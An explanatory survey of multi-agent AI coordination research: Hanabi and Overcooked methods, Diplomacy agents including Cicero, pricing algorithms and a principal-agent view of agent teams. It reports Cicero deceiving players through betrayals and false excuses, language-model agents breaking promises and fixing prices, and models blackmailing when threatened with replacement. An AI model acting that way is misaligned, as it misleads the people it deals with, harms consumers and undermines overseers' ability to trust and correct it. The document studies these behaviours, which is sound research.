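In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found a deeper problem with Other-Play, which can have several incompatible best solutions. Suppose two friends can meet at a museum or a café, each worth 1, or in a park, worth 0.5. If one goes to the museum and the other to the park next door, they may see each other, which is worth 0.1. This means the museum and the café are not interchangeable, so shuffling labels doesn't help, but each is still a best solution. One training run may produce agents that go to the museum, and another may produce agents that go to the café. Treutlein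 and colleagues proved that a tie-breaking rule solves the formal problem, but they concluded that the formal problem must be the wrong one, since the aim had been to avoid such arbitrary rules.

### Off-Belief Learning

Off-Belief Learning directly addresses how agents interpret moves. It starts with a reference policy, usually random play. The agent interprets past moves as if they came from the reference policy, but expects everyone to play well from now on.

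In a small game that shows the effect, Anna sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Ben can guess which it is or decline to guess. They get 10 if he guesses right, lose 10 if he guesses wrong, and get 0.5 if he declines. Anna can switch on a light, end the game for a reward of 1, or give up 5 to remove a barrier so that Ben sees the pet.

Self-play agents use the light as a code and earn 10 with a familiar partner. In cross-play, about half the pairs have opposite codes and lose 10. Under Off-Belief Learning, Ben treats the light as random, so he learns nothing from it and declines to guess, which makes the light worth 0.5 to Anna. Ending the game is worth 1, and removing the barrier is worth 10 − 5 = 5. She therefore removes the barrier, so any partner in Ben's role can understand what he sees.

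Hu and colleagues proved that a given reference policy and a fixed level of randomness in the agent's choices lead to only one policy. Separate runs should therefore produce the same policy. They also repeated the process, using the first policy as the reference for a second and so on, which gradually reintroduces conventions. The table gives average Hanabi scores from their 2021 tests.

| Method | With itself | In cross-play | With a clone of human players |
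|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The self-play agents used a different kind of network, so their row is only roughly comparable to the others. The first level scored nearly 21 out of 25 without any conventions. But the last column comes from a network trained on records of online games, and no people took part in these tests.

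The guarantee holds only when players take turns. If both pull a lever at the same time, there are no earlier moves to reinterpret, and the method becomes ordinary self-play. A designer can avoid this by imposing an order on the moves, but the choice of order may change the result, so separate designers would have to agree on that order as well as on the reference policy.

Even a perfect solution to this problem would not reproduce how experienced people play. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, calculated how often each play in a Hanabi game should fail if the player knew only the literal content of the hints. People's plays failed 26 percentage points less often than that. The margin was under 2 percentage points for level 1 of Off-Belief Learning and nearly 22 for level 5. Most of the remaining gap between people and level 5 came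 from hints about one card that meant the partner should play a different one, which no level had learned to use. The human players came from an online community that publishes its conventions and teaches them to newcomers. Their conventions don't necessarily make them better players, though, since level 5 had an average score of 24.16 and the human games averaged 18.52.

### Training with varied partners

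Another approach is to train the agent with many different partners. Fictitious Co-Play, a popular version, trains several self-play agents and keeps copies from different stages of their training, so that the final agent practises with both beginners and experts. It works to the extent that those partners resemble the strangers the agent will meet.

It is hard to train partners that differ in useful ways. If they are rewarded for scoring badly with one another, they learn to sabotage the work. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by requiring every partner's policy to be a best response to some possible policy. This rule allows a cook who always goes clockwise, because that is sensible alongside another cook who does the same, but excludes one who refuses to deliver soup. It also brings back a weak form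 of the assumption that partners are rational, so it may exclude some mistakes that real people make.

Kang and colleagues create variety by penalising partners for coming near a chosen state, such as standing on a particular square, so the partners have to find another way to do the job. The method avoids blocking essential states, such as picking up a plate, because agents learn little from practising with a partner that can't do the job. The table gives the results in four of the original kitchens.

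| Kitchen | Self-play, with itself | Self-play, cross-play | Fictitious Co-Play, cross-play | State blocking, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 107 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 166 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 227 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 140 | 160 |

State blocking also had the highest scores in all five kitchens with human proxies and with 40 real people.

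Jha and colleagues varied the kitchens instead. They trained a single agent by self-play on randomly generated layouts, which requires a program that can produce them. Such an agent can't rely on a memorised route and has to learn something more general about cooking together. Eighty people played with the agents in two kitchens that were new to the agents. The agents scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T, which had trained in the test kitchens with a partner that acted partly at random. Even so, people rated the agents from varied kitchens as more adaptable and less frustrating than E3T, and bumped into them less often. The shared reward is therefore an incomplete measure of what people want from a partner. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that adapts to a person's poor plan will score less than one that ignores it.

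*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent with varied partners in varied kitchens. The agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner. In tests with 73 people in two unfamiliar kitchens, it scored higher than agents trained with five other methods, including that of Jha and colleagues.

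The ranking of these methods is not settled. Jha and colleagues found that training on varied kitchens beat Fictitious Co-Play in cross-play, while Kang and colleagues found the reverse in three of the four kitchens in the table. Tests with people are better evidence, but most have used small kitchens and games lasting no more than a few minutes.

### Programs written by language models

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, November 2026) reported a large improvement from a method that needs neither a list of symmetries nor a set of partners. The researchers asked language models to write a program that would play well with programs written independently. Each model had two hours to write its program, test it with a copy of itself and revise it. The finished program then played without further help from the model.

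One of their tests was Overcooked V2, a harder version of the cooking game. Some of its layouts, labelled "test-time", require partners to establish a convention during play.

| | Demo Cook Simple, with itself | Demo Cook Simple, cross-play | Test-time Simple, with itself | Test-time Simple, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 172 | 36 | 145 | −81 |
| Other-Play | 149 | 47 | 121 | −3 |
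| Fictitious Co-Play | 22 | 1 | 35 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 198 | 191 | 161 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 | 196 | 174 | 172 |

Programs from different models also worked well together. Weaker models did worse. Earlier researchers had found that programs by models such as GPT-5.2 failed even at simple coordination tasks, but those models had only one attempt to write them.

In Hanabi, the programs scored about 18 to 21 in cross-play, while the best specialised methods scored about 24. The researchers then gave the models a written guide to a set of human conventions and tested the programs with a bot that follows those conventions. Claude Fable 5.1's score with this bot rose from 14.87 to 20.25, compared with 5.19 for Off-Belief Learning. The guide didn't help Fable with bots trained on records of human games. Its score with them went from 19.34 to 18.17, a difference small enough to be chance.

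### Whether shared knowledge solves equilibrium selection

People often coordinate by using knowledge from outside the game. In an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, two friends who have lost each other in New York must guess where to meet. The payoffs are the same wherever they meet, but some places are better known. Other-Play deliberately prevents agents from using such knowledge by treating labels as meaningless. Language models can use it because they are trained on a great deal of text about how people cook, share work and play games.

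In Hanabi, the models used such knowledge. They earned 83% to 89% of the available points when asked to recall the human conventions. This probably explains why Fable, even before it received the guide, did so much better than Off-Belief Learning when paired with the convention-following bot.

Memory is a less convincing explanation in Overcooked V2. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six layouts or describe what made them difficult, and none of the four models tested could reproduce a layout exactly. The models' programs also worked well together in two new layouts that the researchers designed. These checks make it unlikely that the models had memorised solutions, but two programs could still match because the models that wrote them share a general habit, such as dividing the work in the obvious way. Runs of the same model share all its knowledge, and different companies' models have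 presumably learned from much of the same text.

Shared knowledge alone doesn't make programs compatible. When the researchers asked only for a high score with a copy, the more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play scores. The same models wrote compatible programs when asked for them, which suggests that they were working out what a stranger would understand. Fable also wrote alternative partners to test its programs against. Some programs signalled a convention during play, detected when the partner departed from it and switched to another, so they didn't need to have chosen the right equilibrium in advance.

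The models therefore seem to coordinate much as people do, by drawing on a common background and adjusting to their partner. This works in practice, but it is not a general rule for choosing among equilibria, and it may fail with a partner from a different background. Chirra and colleagues tested only programs and bots, so they have not shown how well these programs would play with people.

For Hanabi, they also combined the two approaches by training a neural network through self-play while encouraging it to choose the same moves as a program that followed the written conventions. The version based on Astra's program scored 24.14 in cross-play, 21.97 with the convention-following bot and 21.75 with the bots trained on human games. The written conventions determine which equilibrium the network learns, and self-play improves its play within that equilibrium.

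## Diplomacy, where rivals must also cooperate

Partners in Overcooked and Hanabi share a single reward. Diplomacy, a board game set in Europe just before the First World War, has seven players with conflicting aims who need one another's help. Each player moves armies and fleets around a map with 34 supply centres, and anyone who controls 18 wins. All players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can move, hold, carry an army across water or support another unit, including a rival's. An attack on a defended province usually fails without support. In the full game, players negotiate in private before each turn, but no promise is binding. In the silent version, called no-press or gunboat, they can signal only through their moves.

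If nobody reaches 18 centres, a common scoring rule divides the win in proportion to the square of each player's number of centres. Survivors with 16, 12 and 6 centres would get 59%, 33% and 8%. Each of seven equally good players would average 14.3%.

These shares always add up to 100%, so the game is zero-sum. But as in six-player poker, an equilibrium policy doesn't protect a player from losing, because two players can both gain at the expense of a third.

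### An agent with no human examples

Suppose two allies can take a province if one attacks and the other supports. Either ally could be the attacker by convention, but an agent that has learned one convention will fail among players who use the other, because a support order does nothing unless it exactly matches the move it supports.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) found signs of this problem in DORA, an agent that learned the silent game entirely by self-play. DORA used a version of Nash-Q. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions on a turn, so DORA considered only a small set of them and added better replies that it found by changing a few neighbouring orders.

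In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA averaged 87% in 26 games with top human players, or 78% after an adjustment for luck. But programs the researchers trained specifically to beat it won 86% to 90% of their games, depending on how thoroughly DORA searched, which shows that a program can beat top human players and still be far from an equilibrium.

The result was different in the seven-player game. In the table below, SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games. The "human-started" agent was trained like DORA but began with networks trained on human games.

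| One copy of | Among six copies of | Average score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did slightly worse than average among human-like agents, while a human-like agent among DORAs was almost wiped out. DORA also failed among agents that had learned by the same method, so poor play alone can't explain this. The human-started agent showed that a lone outsider doesn't always lose. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that separate runs probably reach different equilibria, and that the starting point affects which one. They could not confirm that any of these groups was exactly at an equilibrium, because their method doesn't guarantee reaching one with seven players.

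### Planning that stays close to human play

The obvious remedy is to copy people. However, a network that only imitates human games tends to play worse than the people it imitates, because it picks up their habits without their planning. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined imitation with payoff maximisation. Each player in their model chooses the policy π that maximises

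expected payoff of π − λ × KL(π, τ)

The penalty is the one in magnetic mirror descent, with the imitation network's policy τ (tau) as the magnet, and λ (lambda) sets the cost of departing from human habits. If u(a) is the expected payoff of action a given what the others do, the best policy is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(u(a)/λ)

This is Boltzmann choice with β = 1/λ, except that each action starts with a weight equal to its human probability.

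Suppose people choose an action worth 0 90% of the time and an action worth 1 the other 10%. At λ = 1, the weights are 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 and 0.1 × e¹ ≈ 0.27, so the better action has a probability of 0.27/1.17 ≈ 0.23. At λ = 0.1, its weight is 0.1 × e¹⁰ ≈ 2,203 and its probability is nearly 1. The two actions are equally likely when λ is about 0.46. An action that people never take has a probability of zero however good it is.

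Since u(a) depends on what the other players do, the program still has to search for an equilibrium. It repeatedly adjusts each player's policy to the others' in a modified game where each player is rewarded both for winning and for playing like a person. Jacob and colleagues call this method piKL and proved that it converges to an equilibrium of the modified game.

They also showed that giving some weight to payoffs makes a better model of people. In chess, an imitation network predicted 53.2% of the moves of players rated around 1900. Adding a search with a similar regularising effect raised this to 54.3%, and some settings that improved prediction also won more than 90% of games against the network alone. In silent Diplomacy, piKL predicted human moves as well as imitation did and played much better.

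### Diplodocus among people

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) puts this kind of planning inside DORA's training method. Its agent, Diplodocus, models players as having different values of λ, between 0.0001 and 0.1 on most turns, but chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001. A gain of 0.01 in expected score makes a player with λ = 0.1 only slightly more likely to choose an action, but makes Diplodocus almost certain to choose it. In effect, Diplodocus predicts that players will act partly out of habit and responds by maximising its own score.

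The researchers tested four agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people didn't know which player was the agent.

| Agent | Average score in 50 games | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 |

The two versions of Diplodocus, trained with different values of λ, ranked first and third by Elo rating among the 43 participants with at least five games. Three experts reviewed games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, and also as the one they would most like to work with.

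The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or to distinguish it from BRBot, which learned a best response to the imitation network. So in games with people, the clearest gain came from having a model of human play, and the extra benefit of equilibrium planning was uncertain. Equilibrium planning had a clearer benefit in games against a mixed population of programs, where Diplodocus scored 28% to 29% and BRBot scored 18%.

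Diplodocus stayed close to human play but still used unconventional strategies. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Meta's Diplomacy agents, describes its style in Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*. As Germany, it built fleets and left its western border weak. This was risky, but most French players didn't attack. As England, it once abandoned its whole homeland, retook it later and finished in an extremely strong position. Zijlstra thinks experts could raise their average scores by copying the German opening, but still won't use all of it, for fear of throwing away a good game. Diplodocus takes that risk because it maximises its average score.

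### Cicero and negotiation

Cicero plays the full game, including the negotiation in English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, combined human-regularised planning with a language model that had learned from nearly 13 million messages in about 40,000 human games. For each message, the program follows these steps:

1. It predicts every player's orders, using a model of human play that takes the conversation into account.
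2. It chooses its own orders and an "intent", which lists the orders it plans for itself and those it wants from the player it is addressing.
3. The language model writes candidate messages that fit the intent.
4. Filters reject candidates that are nonsense, contradict the intent or would lower Cicero's expected score.

Cicero predicts what other players will do without labeling their messages as true or false. If England offers to withdraw, the model of human play gives a withdrawal a higher probability, but the planner also accounts for how much England would gain by attacking.

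In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Negotiations lasted five minutes, and nobody had told the players that these particular games included a program. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure helped disguise Cicero's mistakes.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

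Cicero's designers described it as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They based its intents on games in which players appeared to be truthful, and tied its messages to the orders it was planning at the time. According to Zijlstra, they did this for strategic reasons, because each lie makes the victim less likely to trust the player again.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined the game records and reached the opposite conclusion. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised England protection there and, once England believed it, told Germany they were ready to attack. In other games it broke agreements when they stopped being useful. After a ten-minute outage, it told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

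Cicero's design made this possible in several ways. It recalculated its plan after every message, so a true statement could soon become false. Its intents for later turns came from a model of human play rather than from its planner, so its promises about next year weren't based on a plan. In a test, the filter for messages that contradicted the intent caught only 65% of them. Intents also covered only orders, so remarks about a girlfriend went unchecked. But Park and colleagues point out that a change of plan doesn't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero had arranged the attack before it reassured England.

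Zijlstra reports that Cicero went silent when it was about to betray someone, because any honest message would have revealed the plan and the filters rejected every candidate. On the next turn it often apologised for not having seen the other player's message in time, presumably because people write this after a silence. The excuse was false, but players often accepted it. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs for some purpose other than the truth, whether or not the system has intentions, so regularly using a false excuse to win back an ally counts as deception. Cicero's designers checked only whether messages matched planned orders, so the excuse was not a lie by their narrower standard.

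Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, estimated how often Cicero misled people, which the examples in *AI Deception* don't show. They ran 24 new games and used software to compare players' orders with what the players had said they would do. Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people, compared with 1.5% for people writing to one another. These rates are rough, since only about half of the cases the software flagged were real. People nevertheless thought that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. They knew that programs were playing and could usually identify them by the end, so distrust of machines may explain part of the difference. People also lied in about one in 19 of their messages to Cicero, compared with one in 50 to other people.

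A planner's payoff estimates can also help expose lies. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used Cicero's estimates to calculate how attractive a proposal looks if the sender keeps their word, how much the recipient loses if the sender breaks it, and how much the sender gains when the recipient goes along with the proposal. A classifier that combined these figures with the message text was right about 95% of the messages it flagged as lies, but that percentage doesn't account for the lies it missed.

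### Strategy and talk

Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 new games. They filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games even if every player had been equally good. For each of the seven countries, they also held more centres on average than the people playing it.

Cicero's conversation contributed little to this success. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between copies of Cicero in which three could send messages and four could not. Communication limited to messages about moves helped most, but it added just 0.2 centres compared with sending random messages, and the true effect could easily have been zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. In games with people, Cicero was also less persuasive than the human players. When it suggested a move that the recipient had not planned, the recipient adopted it 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% when another person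 made the suggestion.

This finding is about Cicero, and talk may matter more between people. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) found that people who discussed moves, built rapport or apologised more often tended to gain more centres, and that eventual winners negotiated more throughout the game. The correlations were modest, from 0.13 to 0.24, and success may partly cause the negotiation, since a player who is doing well has more to offer.

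### General language models

By 2025, general language models could play the full game without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave models a written description of the board and a list of legal moves. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. The scores combined survival, centres and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 41.2, and the weakest model scored 29.4. The game engine still rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid.

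The models' style of play depended heavily on the instructions. With ordinary prompts, they wasted many turns holding their positions. With a prompt that insisted on attacking, Devstral-Small won nine games in ten as France, up from three. Duffy and colleagues also found that four models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises, most often promises to support or join an attack. We can't compare these figures with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages. The broken promises also include failures to act, so some may have been mistakes.

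These results show that a program can play the full game, at least against weak opponents, without equilibrium search or training on human Diplomacy games. Human data may still be necessary, though, because the text that language models learn from probably gives them some of the shared expectations that DORA lacked. More capable models have been released since Duffy and colleagues ran their tests, and these may play much better.

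A more specialised model still relied on both search and human games. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, fine-tuned a language model to choose orders one unit at a time, using examples from piKL searches anchored to a network that imitates human players. The model outperformed Cicero in the silent game with an estimated 1.5% of Cicero's training data. It can choose orders without a new search each turn because it was trained on the results of earlier searches. Neither Xu's team nor Duffy's tested a language model in a game with six people, which would show whether the model shares human players' conventions.

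## Pricing algorithms and markets of AI agents

In Diplomacy, a player gains by cooperating with a rival. Rival shops can gain in the same way at their customers' expense, so competition law forbids them to agree on prices. In economists' basic model, shops without an agreement undercut each other until they reach the Nash equilibrium of a single round of price-setting. Economists use the price at that equilibrium as the competitive benchmark.

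Regulators have been fairly lenient towards rivals who keep prices high without an agreement, partly because this seems very hard for people to do, though it might be easier for pricing algorithms.

### Two Q-learning sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this in a simulated market with two sellers. Each product costs 1 to make, and buyers choose between the two products or buy nothing. At prices p₁ and p₂, the first seller's share of all potential buyers is

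q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

The 1 at the end represents buying nothing. A seller that undercuts its rival wins some, but not all, of the rival's customers. Seller 1's profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁.

In the one-shot equilibrium, both sellers charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 each. A monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 from each product, and the share of people who buy nothing would rise from 6% to 27%. Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by where the average profit π falls between these two levels:

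profit index = (π − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223)

The index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. A profit of 0.32 gives about 0.85.

Each seller was a separate Q-learner with a discount factor of 0.95 and a choice of 15 prices. It based its price only on the two prices from the previous period, so there were 225 possible states. The sellers chose prices at random at first and gradually explored less. They could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to collude. A run ended when neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

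The average index was between 0.70 and 0.90 across a wide range of learning rates and exploration schedules. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, it was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

To find out why neither seller undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one to cut its price for a single period. The rival then cut its price too, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54, and prices usually took five to seven periods to recover. In more than 95% of cases, the seller that cut first lost more in the price war than it had gained. Sellers with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish a price cut, kept their prices close to the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the sellers with memory had learned to collude in the economist's sense, by making it unprofitable to undercut.

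### When high prices are an equilibrium

Suppose each of two sellers earns 2 per period when they compete and 3 when they collude. A seller that undercuts a colluding rival earns 5 for one period, after which both compete for ever. With discount factor γ, the two plans are worth

colluding: 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ)

undercutting: 5 + 2γ + 2γ² + … = 5 + 2γ/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both by (1 − γ) shows that colluding is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 3γ, which means γ ≥ 2/3. At γ = 0.9, colluding is worth 30 and undercutting 23. At γ = 0.5, the values are 6 and 7, so collusion breaks down.

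As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, patient sellers therefore have at least two equilibria, permanent collusion and permanent competition. A regulator who expects competitive prices could be right that the sellers will reach an equilibrium but wrong about which one. In Calvano and colleagues' market, the threat of permanent punishment can sustain even the monopoly price if γ is above about 0.4.

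*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to sellers that may not notice a price cut. If the rival notices a cut with probability ρ, the threshold in this example becomes 2/(2 + ρ), which rises from 2/3 to 0.8 when the rival notices only half the time. Restricting what sellers know about each other's prices should therefore make collusion harder.

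### Objections to the Q-learning results

The sellers learned slowly, needing 850,000 periods in a typical setting, or about eight years at one price change every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues replied that profits began to rise much earlier, and that a firm can train its program in a simulation within seconds. But a program trained in simulation will meet a different rival in the market. When Calvano and colleagues paired sellers from separate runs, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

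The results also depend on how the programs explore. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes how two identical programs with no randomness can get stuck at high prices. They always try the same price at the same time, so neither discovers what it would earn by undercutting alone. Such programs charge too much because they have learned badly, and a firm might replace them with better ones. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) adds that there is little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices.

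*Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2023) answers part of this objection by letting each firm choose how much its Q-learner explores. Both firms still earn more in every equilibrium of that choice than in the one-shot equilibrium. Self-interested firms therefore don't explore so much that the extra profit disappears, although in simulations they tend to explore more than would maximize their joint profit.

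The most serious challenge is to the interpretation of the price war as punishment. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market and then froze their strategies. Prices were again high, about two-thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. A forced one-period price cut again started a price war and was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But when the researchers forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival reacted in much the same way, cutting its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. In about nine pairs out of ten, the sellers' strategies led back to the same prices from every possible state, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance.

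A rule that punishes every departure from the agreed price could still deter cheating. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore held each rival's strategy fixed and calculated the most profitable plan against it, allowing any number of price changes. That plan earned on average 17.5% more than the seller's learned strategy, and both sellers were already playing a best response in only one pair. Many sellers also failed to respond to a real threat. When they faced a program that would cooperate until undercut and then compete permanently, 77% undercut it within four periods.

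Calvano and colleagues reported that about half of their sessions reached a Nash equilibrium, with an average loss of 0.2% from imperfect play. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this calculation considered only single departures from the learned strategy. Training length also explains some of the gap, because the possible gain was 10.4% in five pairs they trained until the strategies stopped changing.

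On this evidence, the sellers do reach high prices but are usually not in equilibrium. Each could earn more with a different strategy, but stopped exploring before finding it. Finding it would require knowing the rival's whole strategy, and the rival would have to keep that strategy fixed, so collusion might persist in practice without being an equilibrium. But when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired frozen sellers from different runs, prices fell to about 13% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, because the sellers had learned conventions specific to their training partners, as self-play agents do in Overcooked.

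### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need a long training period in each market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in almost the same market for 300 periods. The agents saw past prices and their own sales and profits, but not the demand formula. Their instructions asked them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

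Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One warned against actions that "undermine profitability", and the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to combined profits close to a monopolist's. They report that the findings also hold for GPT-5.2.

Agents with the first version also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected their prices, the researchers reset runs to an earlier point and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more. This is better evidence of a motive than the price movements of the Q-learners, but it doesn't show that undercutting would have been unprofitable.

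Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers, mostly using a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. They made a seller patient or short-sighted by stating a discount factor of 0.95 or 0 in its prompt, and ran each combination ten times.

| Sellers | Average price | Compared with 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient | 1.80 | +22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | +10% |
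| Two, one unable to see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | +7% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | +8% |
| Two patient, one a smaller model | 1.78 | +21% |
| Three patient | 2.00 | +36% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | +11% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | +3% |

Patience and information had the effects that the repeated-game calculation predicts. The difference in model size barely affected prices, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

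The last three rows understate how far prices exceeded the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers join the market. Under their demand formula, it is about 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. Five sellers therefore still charged about 15% more than the competitive price, and three charged exactly what a monopolist with three products would charge.

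Such sellers can also coordinate to divide a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes simulations in which language-model firms with lasting memory did this without communicating, by specialising in different products. Programs that can communicate may form a cartel openly. A post on the forum LessWrong, *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, reports that models from every major developer used an optional chat channel in a simulated auction to set price floors. One agent proposed, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle".

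### Real markets and competition law

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites a 2024 study that found pricing software raised margins only in markets with more than one station. According to Keppo and colleagues, margins rose only when all local competitors had adopted the software. If the software had only improved estimates of demand, a station without rivals should have gained too, so weaker competition is the more likely explanation. Researchers can't tell from the data whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts, or what kind of programs they were.

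Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, though such firms may differ from others in many ways. They also report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing. Keppo and colleagues consider these uses too recent for much public data to exist.

In US law, collusion requires an agreement. *Learning to Charge More* explains that high prices are therefore generally lawful if independent programs set them without ever communicating. The US cases so far have involved something closer to a traditional cartel. In one, poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement. In its case against RealPage, which makes software for setting rents, the Justice Department targeted information sharing between competitors.

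Fish and colleagues' sellers do not fit this pattern because they had no agreement, shared data or instruction to collude. Prosecutors still expect firms to understand their software. In 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior criminal antitrust official at the Justice Department, warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Tech Policy Press' *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* raises the possibility that attention will move from shared data to the instructions firms write. The GPT-4 experiment suggests that scrutinizing those instructions would be difficult, because an innocent-looking change of wording was enough to raise prices.

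Calvano and colleagues point out that an agency can demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulated market, which it cannot do with a person. The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed a legal test for strategies that reward high prices and punish low ones. But if Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right that a program can keep prices high without an effective punishment strategy, this test would miss such programs. The two suggest monitoring prices and disrupting established pairings of programs, for example through new entrants or retraining. Keppo and colleagues favour keeping a variety of algorithms in the market and limiting shared data.

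### Paying agents to do what their principal wants

A regulator tries to stop agents from cooperating too well, while the designer of a team of AI agents worries that they will pursue separate goals. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) propose treating such a team as economists treat an employer and her staff. The principal, a supervising agent or a person, delegates work to agents that have information the principal lacks and may have different goals.

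Economists call the problem moral hazard when the principal can't see what an agent does after she hires it, and adverse selection when she can't tell beforehand what kind of agent it is. Rauba and colleagues apply these ideas to scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. Sabotaging a current task is moral hazard, and behaving well in tests to gain freedom later is adverse selection.

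Their main example is a mine owner who can't see how hard a miner works. Each find is worth either $2,000 or $500, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from 1/3 to 2/3. On a fixed wage, the miner has no reason to work hard. With a $100 bonus for the larger find, working hard raises his expected pay by about $33, which is just enough to make it worthwhile. The owner's expected profit rises from $1,000 to about $1,433.

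The bonus works because the miner wants money. Rauba and colleagues defend the same assumption for AI agents because developers train them to optimise an objective. But a model that scored well on its training objective may not value what a supervisor later offers it. They cite experiments in which models deceived or blackmailed people when threatened with replacement. These are evidence that goals can conflict, but not that payments would resolve the conflict. Their position paper tests no incentive scheme on real agents. The closest evidence comes from Keppo and colleagues, whose language-model sellers changed their prices when the prompt stated a different discount factor. That suggests a designer can influence a language model by telling it what to maximise, which is different from paying it to give up a goal of its own.

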